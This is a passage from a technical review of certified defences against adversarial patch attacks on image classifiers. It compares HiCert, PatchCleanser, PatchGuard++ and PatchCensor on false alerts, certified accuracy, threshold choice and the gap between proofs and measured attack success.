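The false alert ratio leaves out mislabelled images, although they trigger warnings too. When these are included, one-mask agreement warns on 24.1% of all benign images and HiCert on 56.5%. Zhang and colleagues define their false positive rate as the share of clean images rejected, so it isn't directly comparable with a false alert ratio.

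Silent accuracy follows from the other two ratios and the clean accuracy. If *a* is clean accuracy, *F* the false alert ratio and *S* the false silent ratio, then

silent accuracy = *a*(1 − *F*) / [*a*(1 − *F*) + (1 − *a*)*S*].

A defence that warned at random on half of all images would have *F* = *S* = 0.5, and its silent accuracy would equal its clean accuracy. A defence's silent accuracy therefore exceeds its clean accuracy only if it warns mostly on mistakes. The silent accuracy of PatchGuard++ at τ = 0.8 is only 0.2 points above the 82.5% that MAE reaches without a defence, because PatchGuard++ warns on very few images at that setting.

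High silent accuracy alone is not evidence of protection against patches. Huang and colleagues compare their defence, PatchCensor, with selective prediction, in which a classifier may decline to answer when it is unsure. Such a classifier can have high silent accuracy on benign images without any masks or certificates.

PatchCensor's results suggest that the figures for one-mask agreement are not specific to MAE. With a different vision transformer, PatchCensor raised no warning on 75.9% of images and labelled 91.4% of those correctly. Its false alert ratio, calculated from the published accuracies, is 16.1%, and its false silent ratio is 37.7%. All four figures are within 0.2 percentage points of those for one-mask agreement with MAE.

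### What HiCert's extra warnings achieve

HiCert's 12.7-point gain in certified accuracy at τ = 0.8 comes entirely from correctly labelled images that one-mask agreement already warned about but could not certify.

The drawback is a warning on another 26.9% of all images. These images are correctly labeled, and one-mask agreement already certified them without a warning. They gain no protection, and the user must now check their labels before accepting them.

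HiCert also warns on most of the mistakes that one-mask agreement misses, which reduces mistakes without a warning from 6.6% to 1.1% of all images. Some of these may count as mistakes only because ImageNet has a single label per photograph.

Zhou and colleagues argue that the extra warnings are acceptable in safety-critical systems. They point out that nuclear power plants interrupt production for maintenance and that people accept many false alerts from earthquake detection systems. HiCert keeps 61% of the images in case 2 and only 17% of those in case 8. They consider this a good trade-off where a missed error is dangerous.

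They also explain why a defence that looks only at labels could not do the same. If an attacker makes the patched image and all its masked copies agree on a wrong label, a label-only defence cannot distinguish it from a benign image whose copies all agree. A rule that warned on one would also have to warn on the other, and so would warn on everything.

HiCert's drawback is that someone has to check its warnings. At τ = 0.8, only 29% of its warnings on benign images concern a wrong label, compared with 45% for one-mask agreement. People who find that the label was correct in about seven of every ten such warnings may start to check them less carefully.

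How much false warnings matter depends on what happens after a warning. Zhang and colleagues give three examples: a moderator reviews an upload, an access gate asks for a second form of identification, or a self-driving car makes a safe stop. Asking for a second form of identification half the time might be tolerable, but a car that stopped at half of all road signs would be unusable.

Zhou and colleagues suggest taking several photographs of an item in quick succession before deciding. This could remove some false warnings, since HiCert often treats similar images differently. But a patch on the item would appear in every photograph, so if one photograph without a warning were enough to clear the item, the attacker would get several chances to avoid a warning.

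### The choice of threshold

Raising τ makes HiCert warn on more mistakes, but also on more correct labels. The last column below shows how many extra correctly labelled images trigger a warning for each extra mistake caught, compared with the row above. It is calculated from the published shares and ratios.

| τ | False alert ratio | Silent accuracy | False silent ratio | Extra false warnings per extra mistake caught |
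|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one-mask agreement) | 16.0% | 91.3% | 37.9% | – |
| 0.5 | 25.6% | 94.3% | 21.3% | 2.7 |
| 0.6 | 30.9% | 95.5% | 15.5% | 4.3 |
| 0.7 | 37.6% | 96.6% | 10.3% | 6.0 |
| 0.8 | 48.6% | 97.5% | 6.1% | 12 |
| 0.9 | 83.4% | 98.6% | 1.3% | 34 |

When Zhou and colleagues varied τ in steps of 0.01, the false alert ratio changed little up to 0.4, rose steadily towards 0.8 and then climbed steeply. Raising τ from 0.8 to 0.9 increased certified accuracy by only 0.4 points but increased the false alert ratio by 34.8 points.

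PatchGuard++ has a similar trade-off, but τ works in the opposite direction, so lowering it produces more warnings. *PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) reports a clean accuracy that already counts false warnings as errors. On ImageNet with a 2% patch, lowering τ from 0.8 to 0.3 reduced clean accuracy from 62.9% to 56.1% and raised certified accuracy from 28.0% to 45.4%.

Huang and colleagues report that their base model labels 62.96% of the images correctly when warnings are ignored. The false alert ratio must therefore be about 0.1% at τ = 0.8, 3% at τ = 0.5 and 11% at τ = 0.3. Lowering τ in this range raises certified accuracy faster than it reduces the number of usable labels, so a fairly low τ looks like a good choice for PatchGuard++ with this classifier.

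### Larger patches and fewer masks

Larger patches need larger masks, which lead to more warnings. For PatchCensor, the false alert ratio calculated from the published accuracies rises from 10.9% for a patch covering 0.5% of the image to 44.7% for one covering 25%. Accuracy on images that raise no warning also rises, from 90.0% to 94.6%, because the images left in this group tend to be easy to classify.

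The attacker's choice of shapes has a similar effect. HiCert loses little certified accuracy when it must cover any rectangle or any two squares with a total area of 1%, but its false alert ratio rises from 47.1% for one square to 55.6% for rectangles and 61.2% for two squares.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how much time HiCert saves with fewer, larger masks:

| Number of masks | 36 | 25 | 16 | 9 | 4 | None |
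|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds per image | 155 | 106 | 66 | 39 | 20 | 4 |

On 5,000 random images, the share of certified images hardly changed, even with only four masks. The false alert ratio was stable down to 16 masks and rose by about five percentage points between 16 and four. For a system that has to respond quickly, running almost eight times faster seems worth this modest increase.

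The result probably depends on MAE's training on partly hidden images. PatchCleanser loses far more with only four masks, but it has to classify images with two masks at once and can't give a warning for an uncertain copy.

### Patched images

All these ratios are for benign images and can't be assumed to hold for patched ones. Zhou and colleagues note that warnings on benign images can't show how a defence behaves on all possible inputs. A silent accuracy of 97.5% therefore doesn't mean that a label without a warning is 97.5% likely to be right when someone may be attacking the system.

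Suppose HiCert processes 1,000 benign images at τ = 0.8. About 435 raise no warning, and 11 of those get a wrong label. Now suppose an attacker adds 50 patched images, all made from images that HiCert could not certify, and each gets a wrong label without raising a warning. Of the 485 images without a warning, 424 have the right label, or 87.4%. HiCert's guarantee still holds because it covers only certified images.

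Under HiCert, 42.4% of images are correctly classified, certified and free of warnings, but an attacker may also be able to trigger warnings on these images by adding a patch.

CrossCert's unwavering certification guarantees that an attacker cannot set off a warning on some images. Zhou and colleagues certified 39.5% of images in this way, only slightly below HiCert's 42.4%, though the base models differ. CrossCert may be the better choice, despite its lower certified accuracy, if an attacker could do damage just by setting off warnings.

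### A checkpoint with assumed costs

Suppose a user is choosing between these settings for a checkpoint scanner that labels the contents of bags as accurately as MAE labels ImageNet photographs. Each warning costs $2 because a guard has to open the bag. The guard always identifies the contents correctly. A wrong label without a warning costs only $20 on average because most such mistakes are harmless.

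The last column assumes that one more bag in every 1,000 carries a patch, that a successful attack costs $10,000, and, as the worst case, that the attack succeeds on every uncertified image. One-mask agreement leaves 30.7% of images uncertified, so the expected loss from one patched bag is at most $3,070. HiCert at τ = 0.8 leaves 6.2% uncertified, so the expected loss is at most $620.

| Policy | Warnings per 1,000 bags | Silent mistakes per 1,000 bags | Cost without attacks | Worst-case cost with one patched bag |
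|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 175 | $3,500 | $13,500 |
| One-mask agreement | 241 | 66 | $1,802 | $4,872 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 349 | 37 | $1,438 | $3,278 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.6 | 403 | 27 | $1,346 | $2,746 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.7 | 467 | 18 | $1,294 | $2,284 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 565 | 11 | $1,350 | $1,970 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 861 | 2 | $1,762 | $2,012 |
| Open every bag | 1,000 | 0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

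Without attacks, the cheapest setting is τ = 0.7. With the patched bag, the cheapest setting is τ = 0.8, at which HiCert costs only $30 less than opening every bag.

The best choice depends on how much worse a silent mistake is than a warning. Without attacks, one-mask agreement is better than all the listed HiCert settings if a silent mistake is less than about four times as bad as a warning. If it is more than about 60 times as bad, having people check every prediction is best. HiCert is therefore most useful between these limits.

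The last column also assumes that the patched bag is chosen at random. A smuggler who could test bags in advance would choose one that the defence can't certify. The expected loss could then approach $10,000 under every policy except opening all the bags.

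## Which images stay uncertified, and why

The uncertified share is the part of the test set for which a defence has proved nothing. It has two forms:

uncertified by accuracy = 1 − certified accuracy

uncertified by ratio = 1 − certified ratio

They differ for images that the classifier mislabels but the defence certifies, which are uncertified by accuracy but not by ratio.

The two forms are equal for a recovery defence, because it can certify only images that it labels correctly. The table splits the ImageNet validation images by whether the defence labels them correctly and whether it certifies them against a 2% patch. The PatchCleanser row comes from Xiang and colleagues, who used ViT-B, and the other rows come from Zhou and colleagues, who used MAE. Figures are percentages of all validation images.

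| Defence | Correct, certified | Correct, uncertified | Wrong, certified | Wrong, uncertified | Uncertified by accuracy | Uncertified by ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 62.1 | 21.8 | 0.0 | 16.1 | 37.9 | 37.9 |
| One-mask agreement | 69.3 | 13.2 | 0.0 | 17.5 | 30.7 | 30.7 |
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.8 | 42.4 | 40.1 | 0.0 | 17.5 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 13.8 | 22.1 | 18.4 |
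| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0 | 0.5 | 11.9 | 5.7 | 18.0 | 6.2 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4 | 0.1 | 15.2 | 2.3 | 17.6 | 2.5 |

For HiCert at τ = 0.8, 18.0% of images are uncertified by accuracy, almost three times the share by ratio. MAE mislabels 17.5% of images, and the other 0.5% are labelled correctly but lack a proof. No certificate can correct the mislabelled images, so with this classifier HiCert could lower its uncertified share by accuracy by at most 0.5 percentage points.

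The low share of images uncertified by ratio depends on MAE. At τ = 0.8, HiCert leaves 25.3% of images uncertified by ratio with ViT-B and 27.3% with ResNet-50. These percentages assume that the paper swapped HiCert's figures between these two classifiers, as the PatchGuard++ results suggested. The certified ratios support this, because exchanging the figures makes HiCert's gains over one-mask agreement exactly match the 16.8 and 9.8 that the paper reports for it on inconsistent images.

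With ViT-B, the mislabelled images that HiCert certifies make up only 1.1% of the test set, compared with 11.9% for MAE. ViT-B is probably more confident when it is wrong.

### Unproved and broken images

An uncertified image is unproved, not broken, and it may still withstand every allowed patch.

However, some uncertified images are known failures. If the classifier mislabels a benign image and the defence gives no warning, an attacker can succeed without adding a patch. PatchCleanser never warns, so this includes every image it mislabels, which is 16.1% of images. The figure is 6.6% for one-mask agreement and 1.1% for HiCert at τ = 0.8.

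The remaining uncertified images may or may not withstand an attack. They make up 21.8% of the test set for PatchCleanser, 24.1% for one-mask agreement and 5.1% for HiCert. Attacks by Zhou and colleagues succeeded on almost all the ImageNet images that one-mask agreement could not certify. For German road signs, they report only that attacks succeeded on more than a quarter of the uncertified images.

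### Masks that hide the object

A masking defence can certify an image only if the classifier recognises what the masks leave visible. Saha and colleagues examined doubly masked images that PatchCleanser's classifier got wrong. In some, the masks hid the object completely, so certification was impossible with that set of masks. In others, a person could still recognise the object, and training on hard masks reduces these failures.

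Xiang and colleagues measured object size with ImageNet's bounding boxes and found that certified accuracy generally rises with the size of the object. In some photographs, the object is small enough for a 32-pixel patch to cover it. A better proof would not help a recovery defence much on these images, because the attacker can hide the object completely.

Huang and colleagues sorted ImageNet images by how much of the picture the object's bounding box fills. Among the fifth of images with the smallest objects, PatchCensor certified 51.0%, PatchGuard 18.7% and de-randomized smoothing 11.0%. PatchGuard and de-randomized smoothing do worse because they combine votes from pieces of the image, and most of those pieces contain little or none of a small object.

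Photographs with small objects may also be harder in other ways, so the same researchers ran a controlled test on CIFAR-10. They shrank each picture from 32 to 20 pixels across and padded it back to 32. PatchCensor's clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 98.8% to 96.7%, but its certified accuracy fell from 88.9% to 66.6%. For de-randomized smoothing, certified accuracy fell from 51.9% to 1.0%.

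A large object can also be hard to certify if its label depends on a small detail. Road signs fill most of the frame in the German dataset, and MAE classifies 97.5% of them correctly. But one-mask agreement fails to certify 23.2% of the signs against a 2% patch even though they are classified correctly, compared with 13.2% of ImageNet images. Huang and colleagues suggest that a mask on a sign is more likely to cover something the classifier needs.

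Results also vary widely between classes. PatchCleanser certified every test image of African hunting dogs, hamsters, rapeseed and yellow lady's slipper orchids, but only two of 50 images (4%) each for "Appenzeller" and "screen". Xiang and colleagues leave the weak classes to future work, but overlapping labels are a likely cause of the low results. The Appenzeller is one of four similar Swiss dog breeds with separate ImageNet classes, and "screen" overlaps with "monitor". The classifier may mislabel many of these images even without a mask.

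### Masks that change the right answer

Zhou and colleagues inspected images that HiCert could not certify even at τ = 0.9. In one group, each image shows objects from two classes. Their example is a photograph of a flagpole and a church, labeled "flagpole". The classifier correctly predicts "flagpole" for the whole image, and still does when a mask covers the church. When a mask covers the flag, it predicts "church" with a confidence of 0.96.

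That answer is reasonable because what remains of the picture shows a church. A better classifier would probably give the same answer, so better training is unlikely to make the photograph certifiable. Raising τ above 0.96 would make it certifiable, but HiCert already warns on 83.4% of correctly labelled images at τ = 0.9. Zhou and colleagues propose developing certificates for classifiers that may return several labels. Kisel and colleagues estimate that between 15% and 21% of the validation images show several classes, so this problem could affect many photographs.

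Images in the other group contain one object, but the mask changes what it appears to be. A combination lock with its dial hidden looks like an ordinary padlock, and the classifier labels it "padlock" with a confidence of 0.95. A real patch might not have this effect, because it is smaller than the mask. With PatchCleanser's 36 masks, a 32-pixel patch fills only a quarter of the 64-pixel mask that hides it. The other three quarters are original pixels. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a future defence could use them, but the patch's position within the mask is unknown.

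### Proofs that assume too strong an attacker

One-mask agreement cannot certify an image if any of its 36 masked copies gets a wrong label. The proof assumes the attacker can choose the label of any copy in which even one pixel of the patch is visible.

Many masked copies show only part of the patch. For example, if a mask covers columns 66 to 129 of the image, its neighbours cover columns 33 to 96 and 99 to 162. Wherever a 32-pixel patch lies under the middle mask, at least one neighbour leaves no more than 17 of the patch's columns visible. The attacker has to change the label of that copy with about half a patch, and the same pixels must also work in every other copy. If no patch can do both, the image is safe but has no certificate.

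PatchCleanser's condition is stricter still, because one wrong label among 666 masked copies fails the image. If each copy had an independent 0.1% chance of a wrong label, about half of all images would fail. Real errors tend to occur together on difficult images, so the effect is smaller but still large. Using the same set of masks, Xiang and colleagues certified 74.3% of images for detection and 62.1% for recovery. About 12% of images therefore pass with each mask alone and fail only when a second mask is added.

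### Certificates for mislabelled images

One-mask agreement almost never certifies an image that the classifier gets wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested it with MAE against patches of 32, 64 and 96 pixels, and it certified only 1 of the 8,751 mislabelled ImageNet images. It must have certified that image at 64 or 96 pixels, since it certified none at 32. With ResNet-50 and a 32-pixel patch, it certified nine mislabelled images. At τ = 0.8, HiCert certifies about two thirds of the images that MAE mislabels.

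Researchers disagree about whether it is useful to certify mislabelled images. Zhou and colleagues think it is, because an attacker who is satisfied with the existing wrong label only has to suppress the warning. One-mask agreement warns on mislabelled images that make up 10.9% of the test set, but it can't guarantee that these warnings will survive a patch. HiCert certifies mislabelled images that make up 11.9% of the test set, and on these a patch can remove the warning only if it also corrects the label.

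Huang and colleagues use certified accuracy to estimate the probability that a prediction is both correct and robust, so a misclassified image counts as a failure even if the defence can prove that the prediction is robust. They attribute such mistakes to the base model.

A certificate for a mislabelled image can give the user a dependable warning but never a correct label, so it is of little use in a system that has to act on the label by itself. The certified ratio is also easier to inflate than certified accuracy, because a defence that always warns reaches a ratio of 100%.

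### Larger patches

The share of images left uncertified grows with patch size, mainly because larger patches need larger masks. Huang and colleagues tested PatchCensor on ImageNet at seven patch sizes, each time after further training on partly hidden images. The table is calculated from their results.

| Side of patch | Share of image | Correct, certified | Correct, uncertified | Uncertified by accuracy | Uncertified by ratio |
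|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 0.5% | 73.7% | 9.0% | 26.3% | 18.1% |
| 32 pixels | 2.0% | 69.4% | 13.3% | 30.6% | 24.1% |
| 48 pixels | 4.6% | 65.0% | 17.7% | 35.0% | 29.7% |
| 64 pixels | 8.2% | 60.5% | 22.1% | 39.5% | 35.1% |
| 80 pixels | 12.8% | 55.4% | 27.2% | 44.6% | 40.9% |
| 96 pixels | 18.4% | 50.7% | 31.9% | 49.3% | 46.2% |
| 112 pixels | 25.0% | 45.6% | 36.9% | 54.4% | 51.8% |

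The classifier mislabels about 17% of images at every patch size, so when certification requires a correct label, nearly all the growth in the uncertified share comes from correctly labelled images that lose their proof. PatchCensor uses the label-change definition, under which a mislabelled image can be certified if all its masked copies keep the same wrong label. Such images fall from 8.2% of the test set to 2.6% as patches grow, presumably because large masks usually change a wrong label. This decline brings the uncertified shares under the two definitions closer together.

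HiCert's certification rate declines more slowly as patches grow, so it leaves far fewer images uncertified. Against a 112-pixel patch, with MAE and τ = 0.8, the share of images left uncertified, measured by accuracy, is at most 26% for HiCert, about 53% for one-mask agreement and about 78% for PatchGuard++.

### Other shapes and several patches

The share of images left uncertified can depend heavily on which patch shapes are allowed, even when the maximum area is the same. When Xiang and colleagues allowed any rectangle covering up to 1% of the image instead of only a square, the share of images classified correctly but not certified rose from 16.0% to 35.6% on their sample of 500.

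The size of the masks explains much of this. With six masks along each axis, a defence against a square patch covering 1% of the image uses masks that each hide 6% of the image. A defence against a strip of 5 by 224 pixels needs six masks that are each 41 pixels wide and span the entire image, hiding 18% of it. Two of these masks together can hide more than a third of the image.

Masking also makes two small patches harder to certify against than one large patch. PatchCleanser may need four masks for two 1% squares, and these can hide 25% of the image, whereas the two masks for a single 2% square hide at most 16%.

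Zhou and colleagues tested HiCert on 5,000 images with a total patch area of 1%, and the two forms of the uncertified share gave different impressions:

| Allowed patches | Uncertified by accuracy | Uncertified by ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One square | 18.0% | 5.9% |
| One rectangle of any shape | 18.9% | 7.8% |
| Two squares | 19.8% | 9.9% |

From one square to two, the share of uncertified images rises by two thirds when measured by ratio, but by only a tenth when measured by accuracy, because the classifier's own mistakes make up most of the share measured by accuracy.

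### When the patch is larger than assumed

A certificate for a 32-pixel patch guarantees nothing against an attacker who can use a larger one and choose where to put it. PatchCleanser's 36 masks for a 32-pixel patch are 64 pixels wide, so they still hide many larger patches completely, and at those positions the proof holds as before. The layout of the masks gives the share of positions that remain protected:

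| Side of real patch | Positions at which some mask hides it completely |
|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 100% |
| 33 pixels | 96% |
| 40 pixels | 66% |
| 48 pixels | 33% |
| 64 pixels | 0.1% |
| 65 pixels or more | 0% |

If a patch is even one pixel wider than the masks are designed to cover, no mask fully covers it at some positions. An attacker who knows the masks can choose one of these positions, for example by starting a 33-pixel patch at column 32. The attack may still fail, but the certificate no longer rules it out.

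Overestimating the patch size is safe but reduces the number of certified images. When Xiang and colleagues overestimated the area of a 32-pixel patch by up to four times, clean accuracy hardly changed and certified accuracy fell gradually. With a fourfold overestimate, PatchCleanser uses masks for a 64-pixel patch and certifies 46.1% of images instead of 62.1%. These certificates hold against any square patch up to 64 pixels wide.

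## Success rates of patch attacks that are actually run

Attacks give an upper bound on a defence's robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound. An attack's success rate depends on how hard the attacker searched and which images the tester counted, so two papers can report very different rates for the same classifier.

### How an attacker searches for a patch

Most attacks on ImageNet classifiers use the classifier's own gradient. The attacker picks a position, fills the patch with random pixels *z* and pastes it into the image *x* to make *x*′. A loss function L measures how wrong the classifier is on *x*′. Its gradient gives, for each pixel value in the patch, the direction of change that increases the loss. The attacker moves every value a small step in that direction and repeats:

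*z* ← clip(*z* + α × sign(∇L(*f*(*x*′), *y*)))

Here α is the step size, "sign" keeps only the direction of each change, and "clip" keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1.

The search can get stuck at a patch that no small step improves, even though a very different patch would work. Attackers therefore restart from new random pixels and keep the best result. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) used 80 random starts with 150 steps each, or 12,000 steps per image. Each step had size 0.05, so 20 steps could turn a black pixel white, and 150 left plenty of room to change direction. Saxena and colleagues used only 100 steps from a single start in their tests on road signs.

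A patch's success also depends heavily on its position. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, pasted ready-made patches that work on many images at every second pixel position on ImageNet photographs. Among images that the ResNet-50 classifier had labelled correctly, a 50 by 50 pixel patch, about 5% of the image, changed the label of 39% at random positions and 84% at the best position for each image.

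Another of their patches, designed to make the classifier see an electric guitar, did worse at random positions (32%) but better at the best ones (94%), so which patch is stronger depends on how the attacker places it. Even a 10 by 10 pixel version of the first patch worked in at least one position on 69% of the images. A patch of this size covers 0.2% of the image, though Kimhi and colleagues describe it as barely 2%.

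The figures for the best positions probably come from a sample of images. The benchmark is meant to test 50,000 images with ten patches at three sizes in every second position. That would take about 15 billion model runs, but the paper reports between 100 and 150 million.

An attacker can do better than random placement without trying every position. Kimhi and colleagues used a separate network that outlines objects, and put the patch where that network's confidence in an object was highest. This raised the success rate on ResNet-50 from 39% to 46% without querying the classifier. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) similarly places the patch on the region that a ResNet-50 relies on most for a chosen class, and compares this with random and central positions.

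A patch made for one image is usually stronger than a universal one. An untargeted attack is easier than a targeted attack because it succeeds with any of the 999 wrong labels, while a targeted attack needs one particular label. *IAP* (2025), an attack designed to be hard for people to notice, uses "toaster" as its target on ImageNet. A low success rate for a targeted attack is weak evidence of robustness, since the patch may have produced many other wrong labels.

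### What counts as a success

Suppose a tester attacks 1,000 images, and the classifier labels 825 of them correctly without a patch. The attack gives 500 of those 825 a wrong label, and the defence warns on 400 of the 500. The other 175 images had a wrong label from the start and keep one. The same experiment yields all of these figures:

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate among correctly labelled images | 500 / 825 | 60.6% |
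| Attack success rate among all images | 500 / 1,000 | 50.0% |
| Error under attack | (175 + 500) / 1,000 | 67.5% |
| Accuracy under attack | 325 / 1,000 | 32.5% |
| Undetected success among correctly labelled images | 100 / 825 | 12.1% |

A paper could truthfully report 12.1% or 67.5%. Error under attack includes 175 mistakes that the attack didn't cause. The success rate among correctly labelled images excludes those mistakes, which makes it better for judging the attack, but it can mislead when comparing classifiers. If an attack reduces a weaker classifier's correct labels from 600 to 300, its success rate is only 50%, yet that classifier ends up with fewer correct labels than the stronger one, which keeps 325.

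If *a* is clean accuracy and *s* is the success rate among correctly labelled images, then

accuracy under attack = *a*(1 − *s*),

provided that images with a wrong label keep one. In the example, this is 0.825 × 0.394, or 32.5%. A reader can therefore convert one figure into the other if the paper also gives clean accuracy. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), which tests ImageNet classifiers against patches with and without added image noise, reports both.

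Some figures called "success" don't measure an attack. For example, *Seeing Isn't Believing* also reports how often a classifier assigns the patch to the target class when given only the patch. A patch classified this way may still fail when it is part of a larger scene.

For detection defences, Zhou and colleagues use the defence success ratio, in which a single harmful image without a warning counts as a failure. The denominator contains all attacked images, including those the classifier mislabels even without a patch.

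The worked example doesn't contain enough information to calculate this ratio. The defence fails on 100 of the 825 correctly labelled images, but its warnings on the other 175 are unknown. The ratio is 90% if it warns on every patched version of those 175, and 72.5% if it misses at least one version of each.

### The attack on HiCert and its rivals

Papers on certified detection usually report proofs only. Zhou and colleagues believe that their HiCert paper was the first to run a real patch attack on such defences. (*MRCert* later used attacked images to test certificates for images that may already carry a patch.)

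The researchers took 500 random images from each of three datasets: ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and the German road signs. They attacked each image with patches of 32, 64 and 96 pixels, using Levine and Feizi's settings of 80 starts and 150 steps. The attack used the gradient of the base model, MAE, and did not use the defences. After every step, they checked whether each defence would warn at each threshold τ. A defence failed on an image if any patched version got a wrong label without a warning, so it had to withstand up to 12,000 attempts.

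At every patch size on ImageNet, one-mask agreement failed on more than a quarter of the images, while HiCert failed on less than a fifth. Zhou and colleagues highlight a comparison in which the defence success ratio was 94% for HiCert at τ = 0.8 (30 failures in 500 images) and 67.2% for one-mask agreement (164 failures).

They do not give the patch size for these two figures, but it is probably 64 or 96 pixels, because they introduce the comparison as an example of what happens with larger patches. In the same sentence, they also report a ratio as low as 6.4% for PatchGuard++, which is hard to reconcile with a 32-pixel patch. At that size, PatchGuard++ certifies at least 13.7% of the images at every published threshold, and no attack can succeed on those images.

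With 500 images, the 95% margin of error is about ±4 points for one-mask agreement and ±2 points for HiCert. The difference of almost 27 points is far too large to be due to the choice of images.

Some failures occur even without a patch. With masks for a 32-pixel patch, one-mask agreement fails to flag misclassifications on 6.6% of benign images, or about 33 in a sample of 500. Counting these is reasonable because the user gets a wrong label without a warning either way, but the failure rate then overstates the attack's effect.

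The defence success ratio, like certified accuracy, has to be read alongside the false alert ratio, which is 48.6% for HiCert at τ = 0.8 with a 32-pixel patch.

The attack ignored the defences, so all of them were tested on the same patched images, which Zhou and colleagues consider fairer. Ignoring the defences also made the attack weaker than it could have been. To get past one-mask agreement, an attacker needs the same wrong label on the unmasked image and all 36 masked copies. An attacker who knew this could choose one wrong label and minimise its total loss over all 37 images, which would take about 37 times as much computation per step. Against HiCert, the attacker would also have to raise the classifier's confidence on every masked copy to at least τ.

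Levine and Feizi's original attack was stronger. Their defence counts discrete votes, which have no useful gradient, so they replaced each vote with the classifier's probabilities and attacked this smooth approximation of the whole defended system. Zhou and colleagues kept the number of starts and steps but attacked only the base model.

### Proofs and attacks on the same images

For a recovery defence, certified accuracy can't exceed accuracy under attack if both cover the same images, classifier and threat model. For a detection defence, the same reasoning gives

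certified ratio ≤ share of images protected against every allowed patch ≤ defence success ratio.

The share of images that a defence truly protects lies between its certified ratio and the share that withstand an actual attack. These two bounds are close for one-mask agreement on ImageNet with 32-pixel patches, where the attack succeeded on almost every uncertified image, so the true share must be close to the certified ratio of 69.3%. The attack did not take the defence into account, but this made little difference here because a better attack could have broken only the few uncertified images that were left.

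Chiang and colleagues found similarly narrow gaps with their own certified defence, which works only for small networks. On handwritten digits with a 5 by 5 pixel patch, it certified 62.0% of images and kept 66.1% accuracy under attack. The accuracy under attack was measured on 400 images and has a margin of about ±4.6 points, so the true gap may be smaller.

A wide gap between the share of images left uncertified and the share the attack succeeds on is harder to interpret, because the proof may be too pessimistic, the attack may be too weak, or both. For German road signs with 32-pixel patches, one-mask agreement leaves 25.7% of the images uncertified, and the attack succeeded on little more than a quarter of those. The experiment cannot show how many of the rest would withstand a better attack.

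The gap is much wider in the road-sign study by Saxena and colleagues. Besides ResNet-50, they tested PatchCleanser with a small convolutional network they had trained on unmasked signs. With this network, PatchCleanser certified 1.7% of 2,000 test images but labelled 72.8% correctly under attack. The share that would survive the worst patch could be almost anywhere between these figures.

The proof usually failed because of the masks over the centre of the sign. Applying just one of these masks gave the network an error rate of 50% to 59%, and PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test. The attack was fairly weak, since it tried only one of 784 possible positions on each image and did not account for the defence.

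A stronger attack could use the failed certificates to choose where to place the patch. If the network classifies a 30 km/h sign as an 80 km/h sign when a mask hides the digits, an attacker can put the patch under that mask and try to make the network classify the other 35 masked copies as "80" too. If all 36 predictions agree, PatchCleanser returns "80".

PatchCleanser reduced accuracy under attack in this test from the network's undefended 76.1%. Patches alone fooled the network on fewer signs than patches and masks together. When Saxena and colleagues trained the network on masked signs, certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and accuracy under attack to 80.9%. The gap between the two shrank from 71 points to 27, mostly because the proof covered more signs.

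Certified accuracy should not be higher than accuracy under attack. If it is, the two figures may come from different images, in which case sampling error could explain a small reversal. Or the attacker may have used a larger patch than the certificate covers, or two patches instead of one. If neither applies, the proof or the code that checks it has an error.

Comparing averages is a weak test for such errors. A defence with 62% certified accuracy could still have a higher accuracy under attack, say 75%, even if attacks broke a few per cent of the certified images. A tester can learn more by attacking only the certified images, because one confirmed success within the threat model refutes the certificate. This would be a useful test for *CertMask*, whose theorems don't prove that the returned label is right.

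Accuracy under attack can also be higher than clean accuracy, which means the attack is poor. For example, Chiang and colleagues tested Digital Watermarking, an early defence, on CIFAR-10 with a 5 by 5 pixel patch. Its accuracy was 45.3% on benign images and 59.3% on attacked ones. The defence always removes part of the image, usually the patch if there is a conspicuous one and otherwise part of the object. An attacker would have done better leaving the images alone, so 59.3% could not be the accuracy under the worst patch. A better attack reduced accuracy to 15.6%.

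### Attacks that take the defence into account

Chiang and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which are designed to get past a particular defence, to break Digital Watermarking and Local Gradient Smoothing on ImageNet.

Local Gradient Smoothing relies on the fact that pixel values change sharply from one pixel to the next inside a typical patch. It darkens the pixels in such areas before the image reaches the classifier:

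*x* ⊙ (1 − λ*g*(*x*))

where *g*(*x*) measures how sharply the values change around each pixel and λ sets the strength of the effect. To break this defence, Chiang and colleagues treated the smoothing as part of the classifier and calculated the gradient through both. The search then favoured patches that still worked after smoothing.

Digital Watermarking finds areas where small pixel changes would strongly affect the classifier's loss, and blanks out the densest one. This step has no useful gradient, so Chiang and colleagues applied the defence when they classified the image, but calculated the gradient as if the defence had returned the image unchanged. This only approximated the true gradient, but it was good enough to guide the search.

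They first confirmed that the defences worked about as well as their inventors had reported, and then ran the adaptive versions of the same attack:

| Defence | Side of patch | Accuracy, attack ignores the defence | Accuracy, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 42 pixels | 78% | 14% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 52 pixels | 75% | 5% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 60 pixels | 71% | 3% |
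| Digital Watermarking | 42 pixels | 56% | 13% |
| Digital Watermarking | 52 pixels | 49% | 8% |
| Digital Watermarking | 60 pixels | 45% | 5% |

The attacker in these tests could only put patches in the corners of the image, where they are less likely to cover the object. The attacker's knowledge of the defence made up for this restriction.

Levine and Feizi certified 13.9% of 1,000 ImageNet images against a 42-pixel patch, about the same as the 14% accuracy that Local Gradient Smoothing, an uncertified defence, kept under the adaptive attack. A better attack could lower the 14% but not the certified 13.9%, so Levine and Feizi's defence is probably at least as robust. However, its clean accuracy was only 44.6%, compared with 71% for Local Gradient Smoothing.

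If defence A certifies as many images as defence B classifies correctly under attack, A is at least as robust as B. But if A classifies more images correctly under attack than B certifies, the comparison doesn't show which is more robust, because A's figure may be far above its true robustness and B's far below.

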